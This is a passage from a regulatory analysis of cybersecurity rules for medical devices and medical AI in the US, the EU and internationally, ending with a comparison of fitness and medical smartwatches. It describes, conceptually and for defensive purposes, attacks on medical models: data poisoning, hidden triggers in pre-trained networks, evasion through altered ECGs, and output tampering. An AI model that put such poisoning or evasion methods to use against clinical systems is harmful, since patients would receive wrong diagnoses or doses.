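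The duties begin when a company files a premarket submission, the application for permission to sell a device. The most common kind is the 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The law also covers premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, and the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

Submissions from before 29 March 2023 are exempt from section 524B. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that if a company later changes an older device in a way that needs FDA review, the new submission must comply. A pump that the FDA cleared in 2018 can stay in use for years without meeting section 524B, as long as its manufacturer makes no such change. Congress preserved the FDA's general power over the safety of older devices, but the FDA has to use it case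 by case.

### What the law requires

The manufacturer must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale. The plan must include coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which is a procedure for receiving reports from outside researchers and telling users about the flaws. McAfee's researchers followed this pattern with the B. Braun pump, telling the company about the flaws before publishing them.

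The manufacturer must also maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. The FDA takes related systems to include the manufacturer's update servers, such as one that sends firmware to an insulin pump, and the device's connections to hospital networks.

The manufacturer must issue updates to fix known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle that it can justify. It must fix critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks as soon as possible. For example, an ageing software library with no known route to patient harm could wait for the regular update, but a flaw that lets a stranger change a dose would need fixing sooner. The law sets no deadline in days for either kind of fix, and the FDA expects the length of the cycle to depend mainly on risk. It warns that even a simple device can be dangerous if an attacker can use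 it to reach other devices on the same network.

The remaining document is a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. It is useful when a flaw turns up in a part that many companies buy. After the SweynTooth flaws in Bluetooth software were discovered, for example, a manufacturer with complete SBOMs could have searched them for the affected chips instead of examining each product.

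The law requires the manufacturer to give the SBOM to the FDA, not to hospitals or patients. The FDA recommends sharing it with users too, in a form that computers can read, and keeping it up to date. A hospital that wants to be sure of receiving an SBOM should therefore require it in the purchase contract.

An SBOM would normally name the library that runs a machine-learning model, but section 524B does not require it to describe the trained model or where the training data came from. A complete SBOM could therefore contain no sign that someone had poisoned the data.

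Congress allowed the FDA to add further requirements by regulation and to exempt types of device by publishing a list, but did not oblige it to do either.

### What happens to a company that fails

An inadequate cybersecurity section first delays the review. Companies file most 510(k)s through an electronic template, and the FDA puts a submission on hold if that section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments.

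The FDA can still reject a complete submission if the device's security is inadequate. Its example is alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a newly identified threat. If further data from the company did not resolve the problem, the FDA would probably find that the software was not substantially equivalent to the older product, and the company could not bring it to market on the basis of equivalence. The example resembles McKee's 2018 attack, which made a nursing station display a false flat line.

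After the sale, a manufacturer commits a "prohibited act" if it does not maintain secure processes or provide the required updates, and the government can seek an injunction or prosecute. A manufacturer can also break older labelling rules if its instructions are too poor for people to use the device safely.

The FDA's powers are considerable, but they work best before a device reaches the market, when the agency can refuse to allow its sale. Stopping sales of a pump that thousands of patients already depend on does not repair the pumps in use.

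### What the FDA recommends

The February 2026 guidance runs to more than fifty pages. Almost all of it is advice, which the FDA marks with the word "should".

The FDA intends to judge a device by five security objectives:

- authenticity, which includes integrity
- authorisation, meaning that people and devices can do only what their role permits
- availability
- confidentiality
- the ability to receive updates securely and in good time

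The FDA applies these five to devices that use AI and cloud services as well as to ordinary ones. None of them guarantees that authentic data is also valid. The FDA acknowledges that cryptographic checks have this limitation and recommends checking that values fall within safe limits where appropriate, but a plausible forged value would still pass.

#### Drawing the system

The FDA recommends at least four "architecture views", which are diagrams with explanatory text. Together they should let a reviewer trace data, code and commands between any two parts of the system.

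The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to, including cloud servers, the hospital network and the patient's home network. The updatability view shows the path a software update takes from the manufacturer's server to the device, including any equipment along the way that the manufacturer does not control.

The multi-patient harm view covers attacks that could hurt many people at once. In the FDA's example, every bedside monitor on a network restarts at the same time, and the ward has too few staff to watch all the patients. For an insulin adviser that runs its model in the cloud, the manufacturer would have to explain in this view what happens if someone alters the model that all patients share.

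Security use case views cover each function where an attack could affect safety, such as programming a pump, delivering a drug or sounding an alarm. They should also cover the device's different states, including start-up and standby. The Contec monitor's network port, for example, came back on during start-up after the manufacturer had supposedly disabled it.

The amount of paperwork depends on the device. A device with a single USB port may need only one of most kinds of view, but a pump with Wi-Fi, a phone app and a cloud service may need many.

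#### Testing it

Ordinary software tests check that a device does what it should, and security tests also check what it does when someone tries to make it malfunction. The FDA recommends that manufacturers provide evidence that each security requirement is met and that the protections stop the threats in the company's threat model. It also recommends searching for vulnerabilities and running a penetration test, in which testers try to break in.

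Vulnerability testing should include fuzz testing, which sends the device malformed or unexpected data, and a search for passwords written permanently into the software. The manufacturer should also look for chains of flaws, because an attacker can combine several minor weaknesses, as McAfee did with the B. Braun pump.

The company should report who carried out the penetration test, how independent they were of the designers, how long they had and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the FDA wants the original report instead of the company's summary. If the company postpones a fix, it should state when the fix will come and whether devices sold in the meantime will receive it. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests after release, for instance once a year.

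These tests suit a pump's network software better than they suit a trained model. Fuzz testing can find an input that crashes the device, but an ECG altered to fool the model is still a well-formed recording, so the device would process it without error and return the wrong diagnosis. A company could pass every conventional test without learning how easily someone could fool its model.

#### Telling users, and planning for old parts

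The FDA recommends that labelling list the network ports and other connections a device uses, the protections it needs around it, and how it responds when it detects something suspicious. Instructions should also explain how to erase sensitive data before disposal. Clear disposal instructions might have helped with the Baxter pumps, whose old battery units could reveal a hospital's Wi-Fi credentials. When the users are patients or carers, who may have little technical knowledge, the FDA wants companies to write for them and to test whether they can carry out any security tasks they are given.

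For each component in the SBOM, the company should state whether the supplier still maintains it and when that support will end. If a hospital expects to use a pump for ten years but support for its operating system ends after four, new flaws in the system may go unfixed for the other six. The company should therefore plan how to update or replace components that lose support. It can also arrange for an independent party to hold a copy of the supplier's source code in case the supplier stops supporting it.

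The FDA also suggests that companies track what share of known vulnerabilities they have fixed, how long each fix takes to develop, and how long it then takes to reach devices in use. Those numbers would give reviewers better evidence than promises, although a company with no earlier product has none.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The FDA issued an earlier version of this guidance in September 2023, replacing one from 2014. The version of 27 June 2025 added a section on cyber devices, which explains how the FDA interprets section 524B and which documents can satisfy each duty. On 3 February 2026 the FDA replaced that version with the current one.

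The FDA's latest revision of the guidance mainly concerns its legal basis. The guidance now refers to the new Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect a day before the revision. The recommendations on design, testing and labelling stayed largely the same, so a company that had followed the June 2025 version probably had to correct cross-references more than redo engineering work.

The regulation governs how a company designs, makes and monitors its devices. It incorporates ISO 13485, a voluntary international standard for quality management, which makes the standard binding in the United States. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones overall, but ISO 13485 requires risk management in more of the company's work.

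The FDA treats cybersecurity as part of duties that already apply to software, such as showing that it works for its intended use, managing its risks, controlling suppliers and correcting faults. The regulation has no separate chapter on cybersecurity. During an inspection, the company may have to produce records of this work. For a pump with a third-party Bluetooth chip, these could include the requirements the company set for the supplier, its assessment of a known flaw and its decision on whether to fix it.

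Under the new regulation, inspectors can also read a company's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews, which the old one generally exempted from routine inspections. If an internal audit found that nobody was tracking flaws in a device's Bluetooth chip, an inspector could read the finding and ask what the company did about it.

Inspections matter because the FDA does not determine in a 510(k) review whether a company complies with the quality regulation. The agency can use quality documents as evidence that a device is secure, but clearance does not show that the company consistently follows its own procedures.

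### The extra questions for AI

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which includes a section on cybersecurity. Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* (2025) lists seven risks from the draft that an attacker could exploit or cause. The table's examples are illustrations that do not come from the FDA.

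| Risk | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Someone adds false or altered data | ECGs of atrial fibrillation enter the training data with the label "normal" |
| Model inversion and theft | Someone works out details of the model or copies it | An attacker sends an ECG app thousands of recordings and trains a copy on its answers |
| Model evasion | Someone crafts an input to deceive the model | A slight change to an ECG hides an abnormal rhythm |
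| Data leakage | Someone gains access to sensitive training or patient data | A stolen glucose history reveals when a patient eats |
| Overfitting | The model fits its training data too closely and copes badly with new data | A glucose predictor fails when a patient's routine changes |
| Model bias | Someone manipulates the data so that the model favours certain results | A pulse model misses abnormal rhythms mainly in older people |
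| Performance drift | The incoming data changes and the model becomes less accurate | Altered sensor settings gradually make a blood pressure warning less reliable |

Overfitting, bias and drift are common in machine learning even without an attacker. It makes sense to include them in a security review because a deliberate attack could look exactly like an ordinary decline in accuracy. For the same reason, a company that sees its model getting worse may not know whether its data scientists or its security team should investigate.

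According to Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, the FDA wants manufacturers of cyber devices to address all seven in their submissions. A company selling an ECG classifier would therefore have to explain who can alter its training data and what happens if someone feeds the model a forged recording, as well as how it encrypts its network traffic.

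#### Still a draft

The FDA has been slow to finish the document. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list". Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, told a conference that the centre still planned to issue it, MedTech Dive reported. On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved it to the top-priority list for fiscal year 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The FDA appears not to have published the final version by early December.

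Part of the disagreement is over which products the guidance should cover. Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* reports that the FDA received 48 submissions during the comment period, and that some commenters questioned whether the guidance should apply to all types of AI or only advanced ones.

King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* quotes the draft guidance's definition as covering a mathematical construct that makes predictions from new input data. Taken alone, those words could describe the model-predictive controllers in today's insulin pumps, even though these controllers have no trained component.

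A broad definition has some merit for security, because forged glucose readings can mislead a controller whether or not it was trained on data. But questions about poisoned training data would be pointless for a controller that has none. The FDA could avoid this by asking each question only about devices that face the risk it addresses.

#### When a company retrains its model

The final guidance of February 2026 leaves a gap that the AI draft could help fill. The FDA asks for less security documentation for changes that are unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Its examples include a new sterilisation method and an algorithm change that does not alter the software's structure or connections.

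Retraining a model could fit that description. The new version may have the same structure and run on the same phone, but have been trained on poisoned data or be easier to fool. Under the lighter approach, the company would still submit an SBOM, refer to its existing vulnerability plan and report any critical vulnerabilities, but these might not show that the model had become less secure.

The FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change, so a reviewer can still ask about them. A manufacturer that retrains its model would be unwise to assume that nothing relevant to security has changed. The same problem arises when the FDA authorises model updates in advance.

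#### What CR515 adds

AAMI's CR515:2025 is a report on threats to machine-learning devices. It covers 15 types of threat across the life of a model, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. CR515 supplements AAMI's SW96 security standard, so a company can add these threats to the risk assessment it already does.

Some of the threats in CR515 overlap with the FDA's seven, including poisoning and evasion. Others concern the software around the model. In an output integrity attack, an attacker changes the model's correct output before it reaches the user. For example, a hypotension model might correctly score a patient at 85 out of 100 while the nurse's screen shows 20. Making the model more robust would not help, because its output was already correct. CR515 also covers compromised machine-learning libraries, which could affect many manufacturers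 at once, and membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

The law firm says that the FDA has recognised CR515. Recognition means that the FDA accepts a document as a possible way to meet part of a premarket requirement, though using it is not compulsory. A company can submit a declaration that it conforms to the document. The FDA can ask for the data behind the declaration, and falsifying one is illegal.

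A declaration of conformity is more informative when the document it cites sets requirements that are easy to check. Checking whether a company has thought carefully enough about model evasion is much harder than checking whether a battery stayed below a specified temperature, so a declaration of conformity with CR515 should probably carry less weight than the results of an actual attack on the model.

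### What happens in practice

The law firm Hogan Lovells reports a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's cybersecurity questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and access to personal data. The firm gives no numbers, and it advises companies on FDA submissions, so it benefits if they worry about these questions. Still, its lawyers see correspondence that the public does not, and their account is plausible.

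Manufacturers probably should not wait for the FDA's final AI guidance. The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", but section 524B lets the agency require information to ensure that a cyber device complies with the law, and the agency must separately judge whether a device is safe and effective. So even without the draft, a reviewer can ask how an ECG model would respond to a forged recording.

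Public documents reveal little about what manufacturers show the FDA. Mitra and colleagues found that over 65 per cent of public summaries described no security risk assessment, or an inadequate one. That figure is a poor measure of compliance with section 524B, because many of the devices reached the FDA before the law took effect. It is also weak evidence about pumps or wearables, because most of the devices were radiology products. Some companies named proprietary assessment methods, which outsiders could not judge.

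If the FDA published a short account of the security tests behind each clearance, hospitals could compare products before buying them. Detailed results could help attackers, but the type of test, its date and the independence of the testers would be much less sensitive.

#### When false statements cost money

A company that misleads a government customer about security can also be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who make false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

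In July 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that Illumina, which makes genetic sequencing machines, would pay $9.8 million to settle a cybersecurity case. The government alleged that from 2016 to 2023 the company sold federal agencies machines with cybersecurity vulnerabilities, lacked an adequate programme to find and fix them, and falsely stated that its software met security standards. A former employee brought the case and received $1.9 million. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable.

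The department argued that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. Under that approach, the lack of a proven victim, the greatest obstacle to most lawsuits over device security, no longer matters. A company selling infusion pumps to veterans' hospitals could face a similar case if it promised security testing that it had not done.

The Illumina case gives employees who know about a hidden flaw a financial reason to report it, which the FDA's rules do not. But the case did not involve a pump, a monitor or an attack on a trained model, and one settlement does not show how often the government will bring such cases.

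### Is the burden reasonable?

This work costs money and can delay a product. The burden is probably heaviest for small companies, which may have to hire outside testers and may have no security staff to answer the FDA's questions. A delay can also harm patients if the new device is safer than the one it would replace.

The FDA now lists USB among the connectors that can make a product a cyber device, even if the product does not connect to the internet. Malicious software can travel on a memory stick, and a technician may connect the product to a laptop that is online. Hogan Lovells describes clients who were surprised by detailed cybersecurity questions about offline products with, for example, a single USB port.

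The FDA addresses cost mainly by asking for work in proportion to the risk. A company can reuse existing documents, choose its own methods and submit less for changes that do not affect security. It can also discuss its design with the FDA before filing. When the law took effect, the agency gave companies until October 2023 before it would routinely refuse submissions for missing cybersecurity information.

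The FDA argues that early security work can save time, because a flaw found late may force a company to redesign the device. This is convincing for a new product but less so for an old pump whose manufacturer wants to add Wi-Fi, since the company may have to rebuild software that wasn't designed to withstand network attacks. Most of that delay would come from making an insecure pump safe to connect, and patients would bear the risk if the company skipped the work.

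The AI questions are harder to defend on the same grounds while the guidance remains a draft. A company can check fairly cheaply whether its software contains a library with known vulnerabilities. But nobody has set a passing threshold for a model's resistance to evasion attacks, so a company cannot know how much testing will satisfy a reviewer. The FDA could reduce that uncertainty without lowering its standards by publishing examples of acceptable tests for common devices, such as an ECG classifier and a glucose predictor.

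## What do European and international rules add, and which rules cover consumer wearables?

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is a binding rule against poisoning and evasion attacks on medical AI. US law has no such rule. Article 15 does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, and EU legislators may decide before then that it will not apply to them directly. In the meantime, an older device law that does not mention AI covers connected pumps and monitors in Europe.

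Many wearables fall outside medical device law. A company that sells a watch for fitness rather than diagnosis is subject only to consumer rules, which are limited in the United States and increasingly strict in the EU.

### What EU device law already requires

The Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) has applied across the EU since May 2021. A few of the general safety and performance requirements in its first annex concern security. A manufacturer must develop software according to the state of the art and include information security in its risk management. It must state what hardware, network and security measures the software needs to run as intended. It must protect a powered device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop the device working properly.

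B. Braun's older pump, which did not check who was sending it commands, would probably not meet that last requirement. Unlike section 524B in the United States, the MDR's requirements apply whether or not a device can connect to the internet. They also cover foreseeable outside influences such as electromagnetic fields, so they come closer to covering the sensor attacks in *Ghost Talk*, although a manufacturer could dispute whether a deliberate attack is foreseeable.

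The annex does not explain what "state of the art" means for security, so manufacturers turn to MDCG 2019-16, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities chaired by the Commission. The guidance covers secure design, layers of defence, testing, instructions for hospitals and the search for flaws after sale. It also warns that overly restrictive security can endanger patients, as weak security can. It is not binding, and it dates from December 2019, more than four years before the AI Act. The maker of an ECG classifier will find plenty in it about access control but little about forged recordings.

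Europe has no central review like the FDA's. Manufacturers themselves certify most devices in class I, the lowest risk class. For classes IIa, IIb and III, they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess devices. Infusion pumps are normally in class IIb. Closed-loop systems, which measure the patient and adjust treatment automatically, are in class III.

### What Article 15 would add

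Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to keep it throughout their lives. It names the attacks that a manufacturer must deal with where appropriate:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates a pre-trained component that the company builds on
- model evasion
- attacks on confidentiality, and attacks that exploit flaws in the model

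The manufacturer needs measures to prevent, detect and respond to these attacks and to limit their effects. A company with an ECG classifier, for example, would have to control who can change its training recordings. If it started from a network that someone else had trained, it would have to consider whether that network contained a hidden trigger. It would also need measures against altered ECGs like those Han and colleagues used to fool a network.

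The article also covers failures not caused by an attacker. A system must be resilient to errors and faults, which the manufacturer can achieve with backups or a fail-safe plan. If a system keeps learning after sale, the manufacturer must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. That would matter for an insulin controller that adapts to past readings.

Article 15 doesn't set a threshold, such as how many altered ECGs a classifier may get wrong, and the word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the discretion of both the company and its assessor. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. Companies therefore face much the same uncertainty as they do under the FDA's draft guidance on AI, except that the duty in Article 15 will be legally binding.

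Many insulin products may not be AI systems under the Act. The Act covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The dosing arithmetic that Hygieia describes for d-Nav seems to fall under this exclusion, but a model-predictive controller is harder to classify. If such a product falls outside the Act, the MDR still applies, but the list of attacks in Article 15 does not.

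### Why third-party assessment matters

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a medical device is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. The AI system must itself be a device or a safety component of one, and device law must require an outside body, called a notified body, to assess that device. Most medical devices that use AI need this assessment, so they are automatically high-risk, but certain class I devices can fall outside the category.

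Whether Article 15 of the AI Act applies therefore depends more on a product's class under the MDR than on how its model works. Suppose two companies sell the same neural network for analysing heart rhythms. One sells it to help doctors diagnose arrhythmias, which puts it at least in class IIa and makes it high-risk. If the other could describe its product so that it stayed in class I, Article 15 would not apply to it, even though an attacker could fool both products with the same altered recording.

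Third-party assessment also matters because someone outside the company reads the evidence before the device goes on sale. A notified body may notice that nobody has tested the model against forged inputs, but that depends on its expertise. An assessor used to checking pumps and electrical safety may have little experience of attacks on neural networks.

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act narrowed the definition of "safety component". According to Taylor Wessing, AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that predicts when a pump's battery will wear out might qualify for this exception if the pump has an independent low-battery alarm. Software that estimates the carbohydrates in a meal from a photograph probably would not, even if the company markets it as a convenience,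 because a user may base an insulin dose on the estimate.

### The move to 2028

The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, and the law firm Cooley says it took effect on 27 July. It delayed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have to comply by 2 December 2027.

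The start date was delayed mainly because the technical standards were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission had proposed linking the date to the completion of the standards, but the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament preferred a fixed date. Manufacturers now know the deadline, but not whether the standards will be ready in time to help them meet it.

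If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules unless it significantly changes the design after the deadline. If it does, the model must meet all the obligations, including a new assessment. A bedside monitor that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore remain on the market for years without complying with Article 15 if its design doesn't change significantly.

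This gives companies a reason to rush products to market before August 2028 and then leave them unchanged. Small security patches presumably would not count as a significant change, but a manufacturer that rebuilt its model to resist evasion attacks might then have to comply with all the rules.

The legislators also argued over whether medical devices should stay under the AI Act. Parliament wanted to handle the AI requirements for regulated products through each sector's own law. The Council wanted both sets of requirements to apply in parallel, and its position prevailed, according to MedTech Europe, the medical technology industry's trade association. Cuatrecasas notes that only machinery moved out of the AI Act's direct regime. For devices, the Commission gained the power to limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already imposes equivalent ones. Once the high-risk rules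 apply, companies will have to satisfy both laws unless the Commission has used that power.

### The proposal to take devices out

The dispute has since moved to the revision of the MDR, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. The AI Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Products covered by Section A must meet the high-risk requirements directly. The Commission would move medical devices to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. Article 15 does not apply directly to machinery, which has already moved to Section B.

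The Commission could then write AI requirements into the MDR's annex through secondary legislation. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS that the AI Act's requirements would in effect move there. But the German manufacturers' association BVMed, which supports the change, writes in its position paper that it "enables" the Commission to integrate "relevant" requirements. This power would not protect patients against model evasion until the Commission used it to add a rule on the subject.

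The proposal would make device law stricter on ordinary cybersecurity. According to Osborne Clarke's *Revised EU medtech regulations proposal sharpens software and cybersecurity rules* (2026), manufacturers would have to design devices to minimise risks to the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data, including risks from software updates and network connections. They would also have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their devices, and severe incidents affecting the devices' security, within 30 days of learning of them. The reports would go through the EU's device database to national cyber response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

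That duty would help improve the poor record of attacks on devices. Manufacturers must already report serious incidents, but an attack can look like an ordinary malfunction. Under the proposal, a manufacturer that discovered an attacker using a flaw in its pumps would have to report the attack even if no patient had been hurt.

The Commission also wants to put some software in lower risk classes. Osborne Clarke expects software whose errors could directly cause death or irreversible harm to stay in the higher classes, while software with a more limited effect could move down. If a product dropped to class I and stopped needing a notified body, it would no longer be high-risk under the AI Act. So even if medical devices stayed in Section A, reclassification could exempt some of them from Article 15.

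The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of it, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On 8 December, health ministers agreed in the Council on a compromise from the Irish presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). In June, the Council expected Parliament to adopt its position in early 2027. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text.

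EU lawmakers have about twenty months before the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to medical devices. If they finish before then and keep the Commission's approach, Article 15 may never apply directly to an insulin pump or a heart monitor.

### One law or two?

Manufacturers object mainly to doing the same work twice. The MDR already requires the maker of a glucose predictor to manage risks, keep technical documentation and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act requires the same things in somewhat different terms. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. About 90 per cent are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees. A company of that size may have one person in charge of both sets of documents.

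The industry association MedTech Europe also makes a safety argument in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. It points out that Parliament's plan would have kept the requirements on robustness, data governance and human oversight, but let notified bodies that specialise in devices assess them. This makes sense for security. Whether a 20 mg/dL error in a glucose reading matters depends on what the pump does with it, and a device assessor is better placed to judge that than a general AI inspector.

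The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) wants the two laws to continue side by side. It argues that the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine the paperwork and that the Commission has published guidance on how the laws fit together. It would prefer more guidance to another change in the law, and it thinks the AI Act's rules on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity should keep applying to medical devices.

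Moving devices to Section B could also give them a misleading label. Cuatrecasas lists the article that classifies products as high-risk among the few that still apply directly to machinery. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, a device could still be classified as high-risk without the obligations that normally follow, at least until the Commission added new ones to device law. A hospital buying a high-risk ECG classifier could then wrongly assume that someone had checked how it handles forged recordings.

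Germany's technical inspection association, TÜV-Verband, said after the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It repeated the criticism when the ministers agreed their position. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed some progress but warned of weaker safety requirements for AI. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from independent checks and MedTech Europe's members save money when there are fewer, so neither group is neutral.

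Member states are also divided. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments supported a single framework for AI devices. Some wanted stronger powers to set AI requirements for this sector. Governments had also not agreed on how much of the EU's general cybersecurity law to copy into device law.

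According to the same report, the proposal came without an impact assessment because the main features of device law would stay the same. It did come with an estimate of savings, which the European Parliament's *Simplifying and reducing the burden of the rules on medical devices* (2025) puts at €3.3 billion a year for the whole reform. The benefit to companies is therefore easier to assess than the effect on patients.

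Legislators could resolve most of the disagreement by copying Article 15's list of attacks into the MDR before removing devices from the AI Act. Manufacturers would get the single procedure they want, and notified bodies would still have to ask about poisoning and evasion. The proposal's cybersecurity wording is a poor substitute because, although it protects data from tampering, an evasion attack through the electrodes would pass every integrity check.

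### International documents and two national regimes

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) brings together regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan and other countries. Its documents are not binding on companies until a national regulator adopts them. Its 2020 cybersecurity principles, and later documents on ageing devices and software bills of materials, recommend much the same work as the FDA does. In January 2025 the IMDRF published ten principles for machine learning in devices, building on the list that the American, Canadian and British regulators had drawn up in 2021. It published a draft on the life cycle of medical AI in April 2026.

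These documents are most useful to a company that sells in many countries, since it can prepare one threat model and one test report for several regulators. They are much less useful for finding out whether a particular pump is secure.

The main international standard for building and maintaining secure health software is IEC 81001-5-1, published in 2021. It covers activities such as setting security requirements, modelling threats, testing for vulnerabilities and managing updates. It supplements the older standard for medical software development, which covers attackers in less detail. Because it applies to the company's process rather than to specific product features, a company could follow every step and still sell a machine-learning model that is easy to fool.

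The standard IEC 81001-5-1 is voluntary in principle, but Japan gives it more force than most countries do. Japan added cybersecurity to its essential requirements for medical devices, with a transition period that ended in March 2024, and manufacturers normally use the Japanese version of the standard to show that they comply. In the EU, a company can choose another method and try to persuade its notified body that the method reflects the state of the art.

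Britain differs most on consumer products. Since April 2024 it has banned universal default passwords on connected products such as watches. Companies must also publish a contact for reporting security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. These modest rules largely exempt medical devices but cover fitness watches whose makers have no dealings with a medical regulator.

### One watch, sold two ways

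A hypothetical watch measures the pulse with a light sensor and works with a trained model on the paired phone. The company advertises one version for tracking fitness, sleep and recovery, and sells another with a feature that warns of possible atrial fibrillation. The hardware, Bluetooth link and most of the software are identical, so an attacker could alter the pulse data in the same way. The legal duties differ because the company makes different claims about the two versions.

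#### In the United States

In practice, the FDA does not regulate the fitness version of a wearable. In 2016, Congress excluded software for a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device if it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Under its general wellness policy, the FDA also chooses not to regulate low-risk products that make only wellness claims. The company makes no premarket submission, so the duties in section 524B do not apply.

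In January 2026 the FDA widened this policy. A watch that estimates blood pressure with a light sensor can now be a wellness product if the company doesn't offer the figure for medical use and meets some other conditions. Such a watch may need no clearance, while Apple's hypertension notification, which shows no blood pressure figure, needed it because it checks for signs of a disease.

Consumer protection law covers part of what remains. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including false promises about security. Under its Health Breach Notification Rule, the makers of many health apps and connected devices must tell users and the FTC when someone obtains users' health data without permission. The rule might not require a report if an attacker changed a wearer's pulse readings without obtaining any information.

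Some US states go further. Since 2020, California has required connected devices to have reasonable security features that protect information from modification as well as theft. But nobody checks these features before a wearable goes on sale, and what counts as "reasonable" is open to dispute afterwards.

The version that warns of atrial fibrillation needs FDA clearance, so section 524B applies to it, and the FDA will probably ask its maker about the machine-learning model.

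#### In the European Union

The fitness version is subject to more rules in Europe. Since August 2025, the EU's radio equipment rules have required wearables with a radio to protect personal data and privacy. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on products with digital elements, takes effect on 11 December 2027. Companies will then have to ensure their products have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when sold, protect data and commands against manipulation, and provide security updates. The support period must be at least five years unless the product is expected to be used for less time.

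The Act classes wearables that monitor health but are not medical devices as "important" products. A company can assess one itself only if it fully applies recognised standards or an equivalent scheme. Otherwise an outside body has to assess it. So a fitness watch could need an independent security assessment in Europe but not in the United States.

One part of the Act has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its product must send a first warning to the authorities within 24 hours, even if the product was sold before that date.

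The medical version is exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act and from the radio rules on privacy and network security because the MDR covers it. A feature that warns of atrial fibrillation would probably be in class IIa or higher, so the company would need a notified body. Article 15 of the AI Act would also apply from August 2028 if legislators leave it in place.

The boundary is less clear if only the phone app is a medical device. The app then falls under the MDR, while the watch probably remains a consumer product under the Cyber Resilience Act. The company has to work out which law covers a flaw in the link between the app and the watch.

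| How the company sells the watch | Security check before sale | Fixing flaws | Attacks on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, fitness | None at federal level | FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices | No specific rule |
| US, medical | FDA review | Section 524B requires updates | FDA guidance still a draft |
| EU, fitness | From December 2027, by the company or an outside body | From December 2027, updates normally for at least five years | No specific rule |
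| EU, medical | Notified body | MDR risk management, with no fixed support period | Article 15 from August 2028, unless legislators change it |

#### The gaps

The medical watch has weaker rules for reporting attacks than the fitness watch. Suppose the maker discovers that someone is exploiting the watch's Bluetooth link to alter pulse data. If it sells a fitness watch in the EU, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours. If it sells a medical watch, the MDR requires it to report the attack only if it is a serious incident, meaning one that has caused or might cause grave harm. The Commission's proposal would still give it 30 days. There is little reason to warn the authorities later when people rely on the product to detect a heart condition.

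Neither the United States nor the EU specifically requires the maker of a fitness watch to test whether someone can fool or poison its model. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to protect readings on their way to the phone, but it has no counterpart to the list of attacks on AI in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. This hardly matters for a sleep score, since a wrong one harms nobody.

A wearable's security matters more when medical software uses its fitness data. For example, an insulin app might read activity from a watch and give less insulin during exercise, because exercise lowers glucose. An attacker who hides a long run from the app could cause it to give too much. The app is a medical device, but the watch is not, and its maker may not know that anyone's insulin dose depends on the watch's step count.

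Regulating every fitness watch as a medical device would be a heavy-handed response to this problem and would raise the price of many cheap, harmless products. The maker of the insulin app is better placed to act, because it chose to use the data and can limit how much an unverified step count changes a dose.

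## How can a device keep treating or monitoring safely when its data or model cannot be trusted?

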